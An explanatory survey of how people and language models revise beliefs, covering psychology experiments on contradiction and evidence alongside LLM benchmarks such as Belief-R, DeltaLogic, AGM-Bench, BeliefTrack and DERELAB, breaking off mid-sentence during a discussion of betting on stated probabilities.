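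Participants' own written answers fit this reading. In a later study of the effect, *Counterexamples and the suppression of inferences* (Byrne and colleagues, 1999), some reasoners said that they did not have enough information, and others built the added condition into their conclusion. *Suppression and Belief Revision* (2005) also traces the effect to background knowledge. Belief-R, a test for language models, borrows this task, which makes scoring difficult because a model that always accepts the conclusion satisfies classical logic but differs from most people in Byrne's experiment.

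### Explaining the contradiction

In the suppression task, the experimenter supplies the exception. Vasileiou and colleagues asked whether people who face a contradiction find an exception for themselves. They recruited participants online for three studies and gave each person nine problems, three of each type. Type I problems had one rule, one fact and contradicting news. Type II added a second rule with the same condition, which the news did not contradict. In Type III, the news contradicted both rules, as when someone strikes a match and it gives neither light nor smoke.

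In the first study, the 62 participants only had to explain the news. The researchers then classified each explanation by whether it cast doubt on a rule or a fact, and counted those that cast doubt on a rule as non-minimal. In the second study, 60 new participants read the same problems with a plausible explanation taken from the first study, for instance that a feverish person had taken medicine to bring down her temperature. They then said which statements they would keep, discard or alter.

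The third study, with another 60 participants, replaced each general rule with several specific ones. A participant might read four rules: sugar in orange juice gives Tom energy, sugar in orange juice gives Sarah energy, and the same two for cola. Both drinks contain sugar, but the orange juice gave Tom no energy, and the explanation offered was that metabolic disorders can have this effect. Here a revision counted as non-minimal if it changed more statements than consistency required.

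| Study by Vasileiou and colleagues | Participants | Type I | Type II | Type III | All types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: explain the news | 62 | 82.0% | 87.0% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Second: revise, given an explanation | 60 | 79.4% | 91.4% | 85.9% | 85.5% |
| Third: revise specific rules, given an explanation | 60 | 72.0% | 65.4% | 64.2% | 67.2% |

The percentages are the share of non-minimal revisions among the responses the researchers could classify, which were 87 to 89 per cent of the total. In the third study, participants changed an average of 2.14 statements on Type I problems and 2.87 on Type II, where one change would have been enough. On Type III, they changed an average of 3.81, where at most two changes were necessary.

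Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Human-Aware Belief Revision*, offer a reason why people who look for an explanation tend to amend the rule. On their account, people want their revised beliefs to be consistent and also to imply the surprising news, so that they understand why it is true. Suppose someone believes that all worried people lose concentration and that Anna is worried, then learns that she is concentrating. One explanation is that Anna is worried but has good ways of coping, and that worried people who cope well can concentrate. These statements together imply that she is concentrating. Because they include the fact that she is worried and contradict the rule, anyone who accepts them must keep the fact and change the rule. Dropping the fact instead would also remove the contradiction, but the remaining beliefs would not explain why Anna can concentrate.

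An explanation can also give a reason to doubt the fact, since Anna may only have looked worried. But people can easily think of exceptions to everyday rules, and a bare statement that Anna was worried includes few details that could help them explain why it was wrong.

Given this, the extra changes in the third study look less wasteful. If Tom has a metabolic disorder, the rule about him and cola is as doubtful as the rule about him and orange juice, so a thoughtful participant would change two statements. In one of the Type III problems, Patrick's hands did not shake during a speech and he had no butterflies in his stomach, because he had practised managing stress. The same training should help him in interviews, so four rules would need to change. The observed averages of 2.14 and 3.81 are close to these numbers. They don't establish that participants changed those particular statements,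 but they are what one would expect if people applied the explanation wherever it fits.

### Limits of the preference for changing the rule

The first two studies counted any change to a rule as non-minimal, even adding one exception, although the classical notion of minimal change favours neither rules nor facts. Their figures of 83 and 86 per cent therefore show which kind of belief people changed, but not that they gave up more than they had to. Only the third study counted the number of changes, so its 67 per cent measures something different and should not be read as a weaker version of the earlier results.

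The second study is also poor evidence of what people prefer. Every explanation the researchers gave participants was an exception to a rule, and they said it came from a trustworthy source. Anyone who believed that people with coping strategies may concentrate "despite being worried" would almost have to change the rule. A fairer test would have given some participants an explanation that undermined the fact instead.

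The remaining evidence is the first study, where participants produced their own explanations, but the wording of the question may have influenced them. People asked why Alice did not find it difficult to concentrate are likely to look for a cause, and a coping strategy is a more natural answer than a mistake about her mood. One of the nine problems, as printed, asks why sales did not go up when the news was about profits, which would push people towards rejecting the fact. If anything, the choice of rules worked against the finding, because the researchers picked rules that people would consider highly plausible.

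An older experiment with free answers had different results. Byrne and Walsh, in *Contradictions and Counterfactuals*, had 28 students in Dublin draw their own conclusions about alien creatures, then contradicted those conclusions and asked the students to write what they now believed. In the half of the design that used ordinary conditionals, students revised the rule in 33 per cent of responses to modus ponens problems, the form that Vasileiou and colleagues used throughout, and revised the fact in 41 per cent. On modus tollens problems, they revised the rule in 54 per cent of responses and the fact in 18 per cent.

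Byrne and Walsh attribute the difference to which possibilities people have already considered. In modus ponens, a reasoner pictures only the case where both parts of the rule hold. When new information contradicts the conclusion, the reasoner can turn to the case where neither part holds. That case fits both the rule and the new information, but accepting it means giving up the fact. In modus tollens, the reasoner has already used that case to reach the conclusion, and the new information rules it out, so the reasoner gives up the rule.

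The pattern isn't stable across experiments. Byrne and Walsh cite two earlier groups who found the reverse, and in more recent work people again preferred to revise the fact in modus tollens problems, especially when the content described a threat. Familiarity may explain some of the disagreement, since it is easier to think of reasons why a sugary drink might not help than of what might stop an alien ruin from having a force field. But familiarity can't explain all of it, because Elio and Pelletier's students mostly dropped the rule in a similarly unfamiliar story. Those students chose from a list weighted towards dropping the rule, while Byrne and Walsh's students wrote their own answers. The scoring also matters, because Byrne and Walsh counted students as revising the fact even if they merely combined the rule with the new information and deduced that the fact was false.

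The two research groups agree more closely on *how* people change a rule. Byrne and Walsh's students rarely called a rule false. They reinterpreted it far more often, for example by writing that one thing does not have to lead to the other. They sometimes reinterpreted facts too. With more familiar material, a person who learns that a campfire kept burning after someone threw water on it may say there was not enough water. An experimenter who offers only "keep" and "drop" as answers would miss most of these reinterpretations, in people and in language models.

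### Small updates and discredited evidence

All of these experiments told participants to accept the new information. Elio and Pelletier say they assumed participants had already overcome any reluctance to revise, and they cite a large literature in which people reject, ignore or reinterpret evidence against their beliefs.

Ward Edwards measured one form of this reluctance, which he called conservatism, and described it in *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968). In his best-known example, one bag holds 700 red and 300 blue poker chips, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. The experimenter picks a bag by coin toss, then draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets eight red and four blue. Each red chip favours the mostly red bag by 7 to 3, and each blue chip favours the other bag by the same ratio, so the four blue chips cancel four of the red ones. The remaining four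 red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, that the bag is the mostly red one, a probability of 0.97. Most people estimate between 0.7 and 0.8.

When people get new evidence, they often revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough, though this depends on the kind of evidence. Griffin and Tversky argued in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence* (1992) that people attend too much to how extreme the evidence looks and too little to how much of it there is. They therefore under-react to large samples that lean slightly one way and over-react to small samples that lean strongly. A model that over-updates on a single vivid report might be behaving as a person would.

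Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception*, asked students to tell real suicide notes from invented ones and gave them scores fixed in advance. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were meaningless. Students who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than students who had received low scores rated theirs.

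People seem to keep a belief after its evidence is discredited partly because they have explained the belief to themselves. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Anderson, Lepper and Ross gave participants two invented case studies that suggested a link between taking risks and being a good firefighter. Some read that the link was positive and others that it was negative. The belief persisted after the experimenters revealed that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggest that thinking up reasons for the link helped to sustain it. Someone who has worked out why risk-takers make good firefighters still has those reasons after the case studies are discredited. This may also be why Elio and Pelletier's students gave up unsupported conclusions so readily, since they had only just read the sentences and had no reasons of their own for believing them.

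### People's accounts of their own judgements

Vasileiou and colleagues asked participants after the first study whether they had a specific reason for keeping or discarding information, and after the third how much the explanations had influenced their decisions. These answers are hard to interpret because people can be wrong about what caused their own judgements.

Nisbett and Wilson made the classic case that people often don't know what influenced their judgments in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one demonstration, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but about 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all denied it.

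Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe how they reach a judgement. When asked for a reason, they give a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible. A shopper who praises the knit of the stockings is therefore not lying. The shoppers resemble the model that picked option (a) about Anna in either order, except that they gave their reasons only after choosing.

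## Tests with logical premises that change

Computer scientists have adapted the psychologists' procedure into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with automatic scoring. The experimenter gives a model some premises and records its conclusion, then adds, removes or corrects a premise and asks again. Nearly all of these tests mark each answer right or wrong, so the source of the right answers determines whether a high score means that a model revises its beliefs as people do.

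### Belief-R and the two ways to fail

*Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Belief-R benchmark, which is based on Byrne's suppression task. In a typical problem, the model is told that John feels smug if he buys a better fishing rod than Jessica's, and that he buys one. It should conclude that he feels smug. It then gets a third premise, that John feels smug if he wins a chess trophy, and must choose whether he feels smug, does not, or may or may not. The trophy is just another reason for him to feel smug, so the model should keep its conclusion. In Byrne's library problem, by contrast, the third premise suggests that the library has to be open, so the expected answer is that the student may or may not study late.

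Wilie and colleagues used GPT-4 models to write the problems from a database of everyday causes and effects. Five people answered each problem, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed, about 65 per cent. This left 1,074 problems where the model should withdraw its conclusion and 670 where it should keep it.

Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models. Those with more than 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) generally got at least 75 per cent of the first-step questions right. They did much worse on the second step, and many of the smaller ones almost never withdrew a conclusion. The researchers report accuracy separately for the two kinds of problem and also average the two figures into a score called BREU. The table compares some of their results with three strategies that involve no reasoning.

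| Model or strategy | Correct when it should withdraw | Correct when it should keep | Average (BREU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the conclusion | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Always answer "may or may not" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Toss a coin between those two answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3 70B, direct answer | 11.0% | 92.1% | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct answer | 16.8% | 86.7% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, chain of thought | 21.5% | 81.2% | 51.4% |
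| Mixtral 8x22B, plan first | 44.0% | 53.1% | 48.6% |

Llama 3 and Mixtral have averages only three points apart, but Llama 3's results are close to those of a strategy that never revises a conclusion, while Mixtral's are close to those of the coin toss. Models that were better at withdrawing conclusions were usually worse at keeping them, which Wilie and colleagues call a trade-off.

The trade-off may reflect how cautious each model is more than how well it judges what the new premise implies. GPT-4 Turbo answered "may or may not" on 16.8 per cent of the problems where that was correct. On the other problems it was wrong 13.3 per cent of the time, so it gave that answer there at most 13.3 per cent of the time. The difference could be as small as 3.5 points, and in that case the third premise's meaning had little effect on whether the model withdrew the conclusion. If models can barely tell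 the two kinds of problem apart, one that is more willing to express doubt will gain on the first kind and lose about as much on the second.

Prompting for a chain of thought, or for a plan followed by a solution, changed the average score little, but some models improved and others got worse. With a chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on problems that required a withdrawal rose from 14.5 to 20.5 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 16.8 to 13.6 per cent.

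The results for modus tollens are harder to interpret. Models withdrew more conclusions on these problems, both when they should have and when they shouldn't. Modus tollens is a harder inference, so a model that had low confidence in the conclusion from the start might answer "may or may not" without having revised anything. The human standard is also weaker, because the annotators answered only the modus ponens versions, and Wilie and colleagues assumed that a premise that cast doubt on one inference would cast doubt on the other.

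Belief-R's right answers are majority votes, so it tests agreement with the typical person. But its prompt uses a logician's wording, asking what "necessarily had to follow" if the premises were true. In classical logic the original conclusion always follows, so a model that took the question literally would always keep it and get a BREU of 50 per cent. Cariani and Rips found that people withdraw the conclusion even under instructions like these, so the scoring is reasonable if the aim is to match people. But a low score can mean either that a model reasons badly or that it reads "necessarily" more strictly than people do. Belief-R also excludes the problems on which people disagreed, so it can't show whether a model's answers vary as people's do. In Byrne's own experiment, for example, a large minority still accepted the conclusion about the library.

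### Changing one premise, then several

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) took problems from two existing logic benchmarks, asked a model whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain, and then changed the premises. Each problem got only one change, which makes it easier to see what went wrong. The change could add support for the conclusion, remove support, add a fact that defeats it, or add something irrelevant. In the Anna example, removing the premise that she is worried leaves no support for the claim that she finds it hard to concentrate, so the right answer changes from "true" to "uncertain".

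Dhanda scores three failures separately. Inertia is how often a model that started with the right answer keeps that answer after an edit that should change it. Over-flip is how often such a model changes its answer even though the edit didn't affect the correct one. Abstention is how often the model answers "uncertain" after the edit.

| Model | Right before the edit | Right after the edit | Inertia | Over-flip | Abstention |
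|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66.7% | 46.7% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.0% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 95.0% | 85.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |

The smallest model appears to improve after the edit only because it answered "uncertain" every time, which happened to be correct on 40 per cent of the problems. Qwen3-1.7B was always right when the edit added support and always wrong when it removed support or added a defeating fact, so it could draw new conclusions but did not withdraw old ones. When a chain of rules broke, Elio and Pelletier's students mostly came to doubt a conclusion that had lost its support. Qwen3-1.7B's inertia therefore departs from human behaviour as well as from logic.

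Dhanda tested the first two models on only 30 problems and the other two on 20, so each rate depends on a few cases. All four models are small and chose an answer without writing any reasoning. The results show that the errors exist and that researchers can tell them apart, but they are a poor guide to how often larger models make these errors.

Real conversations usually involve more than one change. *ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) adds or removes facts and rules over several turns, and the model must reassess its conclusion each time. For example, a sequence could begin with the rule about worry and the fact that Anna is worried. The second turn withdraws the fact, so the conclusion no longer follows. The third adds that everyone with a deadline is worried and that Anna has a deadline, so the conclusion follows again for a different reason. To answer the third turn, the model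 has to combine the new premises with the rule from the first turn, without using the withdrawn fact. Helwe and colleagues found that current models often failed to stay logically consistent over such changes. They judged the answers against logic, so the result shows how well models revise, but not whether people would do better on the same sequence.

### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates

AGM theory describes a single revision, and its six basic postulates put few limits on how one revision relates to the next. Suppose a colleague believes that Anna is in Spain and knows many other things about her. One message then says she is in France, and a second says she is in Spain after all. The basic postulates allow the colleague to respond to each contradiction by discarding every belief except the new information and what follows from it. After both messages, the colleague would believe only that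 Anna is in Spain and what follows from that, and would have lost everything else they knew about her.

Another gap in the original theory is that it derives new beliefs from only the old beliefs and the new information. Two people with the same beliefs may respond differently to the next contradiction because they would give up different beliefs first. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore replaced the set of beliefs with a belief state. *An Investigation of Darwiche and Pearl's Postulates for Iterated Belief Update* (2023) explains that they required only that each state have an associated set of beliefs, so two different states can share the same beliefs.

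They also proposed four conditions on repeated revision, which they thought any rational system should meet, according to *A Consistency-Based Model for Belief Change*. Let Ψ be the colleague's initial belief state, μ the first message and α the second, so that (Ψ\*μ)\*α is the state after both.

1. If α implies μ, the colleague ends up with the same beliefs after both messages as after α alone. Someone who hears that Anna is in France and then that she is in Paris should believe what they would have believed on hearing only that she is in Paris.
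2. If α contradicts μ, the colleague again ends up with the same beliefs as after α alone. Someone who hears "France" and then "Spain" should believe what they would have believed on hearing only "Spain".
3. If α alone would lead the colleague to believe μ, they should still believe μ after hearing μ and then α. Suppose that news of a missed flight home would be enough to convince them that Anna is in France. If they already know that she is in France, this news must not make them give that belief up.
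4. If α alone would not lead the colleague to reject μ, it should not do so after they have heard μ. News that Anna's phone is off would not have convinced them that she isn't in France, so it must not do so after a message that says she is there.

The second condition rules out the colleague who forgets everything. The message about Spain agreed with what the colleague already believed, so on its own it would have left their other beliefs in place. They must therefore still have those beliefs after both messages.

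But the second condition also has implausible results. Let the first message be "Anna is in France and Ben is with her", and the second "Anna is not in France". The second contradicts the first as a whole, so the condition requires the colleague to believe only what they would have believed from the second message alone. They must forget that Ben is with her, although nobody has denied it, and most people would surely keep that belief. Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision: A Critique* that we cannot decide whether to accept such postulates without saying explicitly what the beliefs and the new information represent. For example, forgetting that Ben is with Anna makes sense if each message comes from a single source that is either reliable or not, but much less sense if the sender simply mixed up two countries.

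### What models do under the postulates

*AGM-Bench* (2026) applies these standards to seven language models, using 2,400 artificial scenarios that test Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity, Extensionality, a further postulate called Preservation, and the Darwiche-Pearl conditions. The models usually accepted new information (Success) and avoided contradicting themselves (Consistency), but they systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation.

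*AGM-Bench* treats Inclusion as a test of minimal change and Preservation as a test of whether unrelated beliefs stay the same. In the textbook version, however, Inclusion only limits what a reviser may add, while Preservation fails when a model gives up too much. If the benchmark uses the textbook version of Inclusion, models both add beliefs without support and discard beliefs without reason, which is a broader failure than changing too much.

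When the scenarios required several revisions, the models showed severe inertia: they kept relying on information the scenario had retracted. They also dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect, which the paper calls collateral damage. Keeping retracted information can break the second Darwiche-Pearl condition, because the earlier message still influences what the model believes after a later one has contradicted it. Collateral damage is more ambiguous, because in the Anna and Ben example the same condition requires the believer to drop the claim about Ben. Whether dropping it is an error depends on whether the two claims arrived as one piece of news or two.

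Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions, but their performance fell faster as revisions accumulated. Success on one-step problems such as DeltaLogic's is therefore weak evidence of how a model will perform in a long conversation. Because the reasoning models started higher, their faster decline does not by itself mean that they ended up worse than the chat models.

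The right answers in *AGM-Bench* come from the postulates, but people do not always make the smallest change that consistency allows. When a chain of rules broke, Elio and Pelletier's students came to doubt a conclusion they could consistently have kept, and a strict scorer might count that doubt as collateral damage. A model with a high rate of violations may therefore be closer to people than one with a perfect score, but only human answers to the same scenarios could show whether the model and people make the same mistakes.

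### Correcting earlier evidence

New information often shows that an earlier piece of evidence was wrong. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses BeliefTrack, a benchmark with two kinds of puzzle, to test how models handle such corrections. In Rule Discovery, adapted from an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, the model sees ten candidate rules about triples of numbers and has to list every rule that fits the evidence so far. In Circuit Diagnosis, the candidates are faults in an electrical circuit, such as a dead battery or a broken resistor, and the evidence is a series of meter readings.

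In one Rule Discovery problem, the model learns that the triple (0, 4, −9) gets a "no". One candidate rule is that the numbers form a mountain or a valley, with the middle number the highest or the lowest. This triple is a mountain, so the rule predicts "yes" and the model should cross the rule out. On the next turn, the answer is corrected to "yes". The model now has to restore the mountain-or-valley rule and the three other rules that predicted "yes", unless other evidence excludes them. It also has to cross out the six rules that predicted "no", including the rule that the numbers ascend.

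Xu and colleagues use both kinds of puzzle to test for three failures. A failed stay is a wrong list after redundant evidence, which leaves the correct list unchanged. A failed update is a wrong list after a correction. To measure failed isolation, they add an irrelevant remark, such as a confident claim that another rule is correct, and count the cases where the model answers correctly only without the remark.

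The researchers run every problem three times and count it as a failure unless the list matches the correct answer exactly in every run. If the runs were independent, a model that failed 26 per cent of single runs would have a reported failure rate of about 60 per cent. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: failed stay | Rules: failed update | Rules: failed isolation | Circuits: failed stay | Circuits: failed update | Circuits: failed isolation |
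|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 47.0% | 60.0% | 83.7% | 43.2% | 62.7% | 95.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 49.0% | 69.0% | 81.4% | 47.4% | 63.5% | 81.4% |
| Trained on rules | 6.0% | 8.0% | 18.6% | 20.0% | 21.4% | 34.9% |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0% | 34.0% | 41.9% | 12.1% | 15.9% | 16.3% |

The detailed instructions told the model to discard corrected evidence and to reconsider candidates it had excluded. They helped little, and the model failed more updates on Rule Discovery with them than without them.

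Reinforcement learning worked much better. The reward for each answer was the number of candidates on both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number on either list. For example, if only the mountain-or-valley rule fits and the model also lists the ascending rule, the reward is 1/2. Across both puzzles and two models, training reduced failure rates by 70.9 per cent on average. It also helped on the kind of puzzle the model had not trained on, and reduced failed isolation even though the training examples contained no irrelevant remarks.

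The BeliefTrack result is relevant to the trade-off in Belief-R. If training only made a model more willing to change its answers, the model would fail less often when it should change an answer and more often when it should keep one. Both failure rates fell, so training can improve a model's judgement of when to change. However, BeliefTrack is easier in one respect, because it marks every correction with the word "correction". In Belief-R, the model has to work out for itself whether a new premise, such as one about the library being open, affects the conclusion.

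Some of the failures may also have little to do with revision. A wrong list counts as a failed stay even if the model's previous list was wrong too. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed 97 to 99 per cent of all the tests before training, which suggests that it could not do the puzzles at all. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues argue more generally in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* that scoring against correct answers mixes up a model's ability to solve a problem with the consistency of its beliefs. Dhanda partly avoids this by calculating inertia only for problems the model first got right.

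One trace in Xu and colleagues' paper illustrates the difficulty. The model had correctly narrowed its list to the mountain-or-valley rule when it learned that the triple (9, −3, −6) gets a "no". The rule predicts this answer, because the numbers only descend. But the model wrote that the triple was not a mountain or a valley and crossed out the rule for that reason, which left its list empty. If the trace is faithful, the model mistook a triple that the rule correctly excludes for evidence against the rule, rather than clinging to an old belief or giving in to pressure.

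Larger models make fewer mistakes but still make many. In a pilot test on 135 Rule Discovery problems with irrelevant remarks, Xu and colleagues found error rates of 46.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0 per cent for GPT-5.2. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also corrects an earlier observation partway through a game, and adds a test in which the model gets enough information to solve the game and has to say which pieces it doesn't need. This is useful because a model that cannot tell which evidence supports its conclusion will have trouble revising only the affected part when some of that evidence is wrong.

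### Resistance to defeating evidence

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tested nine models on rules that hold only by default. The problems use invented words so that models can't rely on remembered facts, such as that penguins don't fly. A problem might state that kitylus are normally atool and that a certain object is a kitylu, then ask whether the object is atool. The model should answer yes, then change its answer to no when it learns that the object is an exception. In some problems, each update comes from a named source, and claims from higher-ranked sources override those from lower-ranked ones.

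The main set has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions. On the easier default problems, GPT-5.1 answered correctly 64.3 per cent of the time and Gemma-4-12B 87.2 per cent. On longer problems with more distractions, their scores fell to 55.1 and 79.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-70B scored 31.4 per cent on the longer problems, about what it would get by guessing among the three possible answers.

Sadhu and colleagues also test for confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. For turns on which a model believes the claim, they compare its accuracy when the update supports the claim with its accuracy when the update defeats it. On the default problems, nearly all the models were more accurate when the update supported the claim.

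Simple inertia, as in DeltaLogic, could also produce this gap, so the gap doesn't establish a bias in favour of the model's own beliefs. A model that always repeated its last answer would have the largest possible gap, because repeating "yes" is correct when the update supports a claim the model already accepts. Turns on which the model starts out undecided are the better test, because there it has to change its answer whichever way the evidence points.

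Several models correctly said that an update weakened the claim but kept their verdict. Sadhu and colleagues conclude that these models understood the evidence but failed to revise. That is plausible when the update states an outright exception. But the models may have read "weakened" in its looser everyday sense. In these problems, a weakening update overturns the verdict, whereas someone whose confidence in a claim falls from 0.9 to 0.7 can sensibly say that the evidence weakened the claim and that they still believe it.

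None of these tests includes a leading model released in the second half of 2026, so current systems may score higher.

### The logician's answer and the typical person's

Belief-R takes its correct answers from people, while the other benchmarks use formal rules, which differ between benchmarks. In classical logic, an exception contradicts a rule, but *DERELAB* uses a logic of defaults, in which a rule can have exceptions and still hold. This is closer to how people treat everyday rules, but the invented words remove the background knowledge that people use to think of exceptions. Elio and Pelletier's students were less inclined to drop the rule when the problem used meaningless symbols, so a person might also answer a question about kitylus differently from one about worry.

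DeltaLogic's defeating facts raise a related problem. If the original premises already implied the conclusion, a new fact that denies it makes the premises inconsistent, and classical logic no longer supports one answer over another. To mark "false" as correct, the scorer has to assume that the new fact overrides the premises it conflicts with. This assumption is the Success postulate, which people do not always follow.

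A larger gap between these benchmarks and the experiments on people is that the psychologists mainly wanted to know whether a person gives up the rule or the fact, and the benchmarks don't test this. Belief-R leaves both in place and tests only the conclusion. In DeltaLogic and BeliefTrack, when evidence has to go, the experimenter removes or corrects it, so the model never has to choose. Even if a model solved every problem correctly, we would not know whether, when told that Anna is concentrating well, it would amend the rule about worry, as most of Vasileiou and colleagues' participants did.

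A benchmark that did offer this choice and rewarded the smallest change would count many human answers as errors. On problems like the one about Tom's metabolic disorder, participants changed about twice as many statements as consistency required, probably because the explanation cast doubt on more than one of them. A model that changed only the statement about orange juice would get full marks for minimal change, but it would still predict that cola will give Tom energy.

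## Tests of how far models move with evidence, advice and long conversations

The benchmarks with changing premises mostly record whether a model ends up with the right answer. Other experiments measure how far an answer moves and in which direction, and some are designed to find out why. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.30 to the claim that Anna has good ways of coping, and later gives 0.60. A user may have reported that Anna read through a long contract in one sitting, which is evidence. The user may instead have said only that Anna's doctor thinks she copes well, in which case the model is deferring to a source. Or the number may have changed after forty messages about stress at work that didn't mention Anna, which is drift. These causes overlap, since a doctor's opinion is also evidence if doctors are usually right about such things. An experimenter has to vary one cause and hold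 the others fixed to tell them apart.

### Updates checked against a model's own probabilities

A researcher can test a model against Bayes' rule without knowing the true probabilities, because the rule also constrains how the model's own probabilities fit together. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with short texts on ten topics. In one text, a speaker mentions a conversation about literature and begins to name a favourite author. The researchers recorded how probable the model found "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" as the next words, and the ratio between the two gave the prior odds. They then added a sentence in which the speaker prefers reading social observers and recorded the ratio again, which gave the posterior odds. Finally, they named the author first and recorded how probable the sentence about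 social observers was after each name. That gave the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule connects the three:

log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

The left side is how far the model moved, and the right side is how far it should have moved, given its own likelihoods. Imran and colleagues calculated both for 6,460 combinations of names, evidence and earlier conversation, and they call the correlation between them the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient.

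A high correlation means that the model moves further when its likelihoods imply a larger move, but the moves may still be the wrong size. A model that always moved half as far as it should would have a correlation of 1. The slope of the line through the points measures the size of the moves relative to the correct ones, and it would be 1 for a perfect Bayesian.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Slope | Coherence coefficient | Moves in the right direction |
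|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.351 | 0.477 | 64.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.329 | 0.595 | 67.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.381 | 0.658 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.457 | 0.739 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.390 | 0.667 | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.482 | 0.743 | 75.8% |

Larger models were more coherent, with a correlation of 0.906 between the coefficient and the logarithm of the number of parameters across all the models tested. But every model moved too little in response to evidence. In the Anna example, evidence that is four times as likely under the claim as under its rival should raise a believer's probability from 0.30 to 0.63. A model with the slope of the larger Llama would on average multiply the odds by only 4 to the power of 0.457, or about 1.9, and reach only 0.45.

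Imran and colleagues don't know why the slopes are so low. They suspect it has to do with the evidence sentences being far less probable, as text, than the names. Measurement noise may also contribute. If the likelihood ratios are noisy estimates of how the model weighs the evidence, the regression slope will be flatter even for a model that updates correctly. The models were also small by current standards and were trained only to predict text, so the result may not hold for the chat models people use.

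### Diagnoses that got worse with more evidence

In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on seven chat models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used 767 medical records from a study of diabetes and randomly split the measurements in each record into two parts. They showed the model the first part, asked it to answer T or F to whether the patient had diabetes, and took the probability it gave to T as its prior. They then revealed the second part and asked again. They also obtained the model's estimates of how likely the new measurements were in a patient with diabetes and in one without, and used these to calculate what the second answer should have been.

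Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.40 probability of diabetes based on the first measurements. It then puts the probability of the remaining measurements at 0.6 if the patient has diabetes and 0.2 if not. Those measurements are three times as likely with diabetes, so the odds should rise from 2:3 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67. If the model answers 0.91, the gap is 0.24 and its square is about 0.06. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all patients. Llama did best with a score of 0.06, so the gap in this invented example is typical of the most consistent model. The other models scored between 0.11 and 0.25, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst.

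Pal and colleagues take the square root of the worst Brier score and call it a 50 per cent mismatch, while their abstract reports average differences of up to 30 per cent. Both figures can be right. For example, a model that matched Bayes' rule exactly on three of four patients and was off by 1.0 on the fourth would have a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.50, but an average gap of only 0.25. Together, the figures suggest that the worst model was close on many patients and far off on some.

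A gap shows that the model's numbers conflict, but not which of them is wrong. The likelihoods might be wrong, because it is harder to say how common a set of blood readings is among diabetics than to guess a diagnosis. However, Pal and colleagues also compared the probabilities with the patients' actual diagnoses. In every model except GPT-4o, the second answer, given after the extra measurements, predicted the diagnosis less well than either the calculated answer or the model's own first answer. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so this tests their immediate answers.

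Newer work also finds errors, though not always in the same direction. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, conclude that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update on text in the prompt. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) followed reasoning models as they proposed batches of experiments to find the best combination of conditions. A second model read each reasoning trace and estimated what the first believed about each condition. The reasoning models over-reacted to the first results, which overwrote most of their earlier beliefs, but later updates were better calibrated. They showed no entrenchment, unlike the models that He and colleagues scored on forecasting and value questions. The kind of evidence may explain part of the difference. A reasoning model has good reason to concentrate on laboratory results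 it has just received, whereas a sentence about someone's taste in books is a minor detail in a text.

### Bets against stated beliefs

A change in a stated belief matters less if the model doesn't act on it. Pal and colleagues asked the same seven models for probabilities on 366 questions that opened on the forecasting site Metaculus after 1 January 2025. They then gave each model an imaginary $100 and the market's probability, and asked it to bet. Under one payoff rule, the model had to maximise the average logarithm of its money. Under this rule, a bettor who thinks the probability of yes is 0.554, when the market probability is 0.454, should stake (0.554 − 0.454) / (1 − 0.454) of the money, or about $18.30, on yes.

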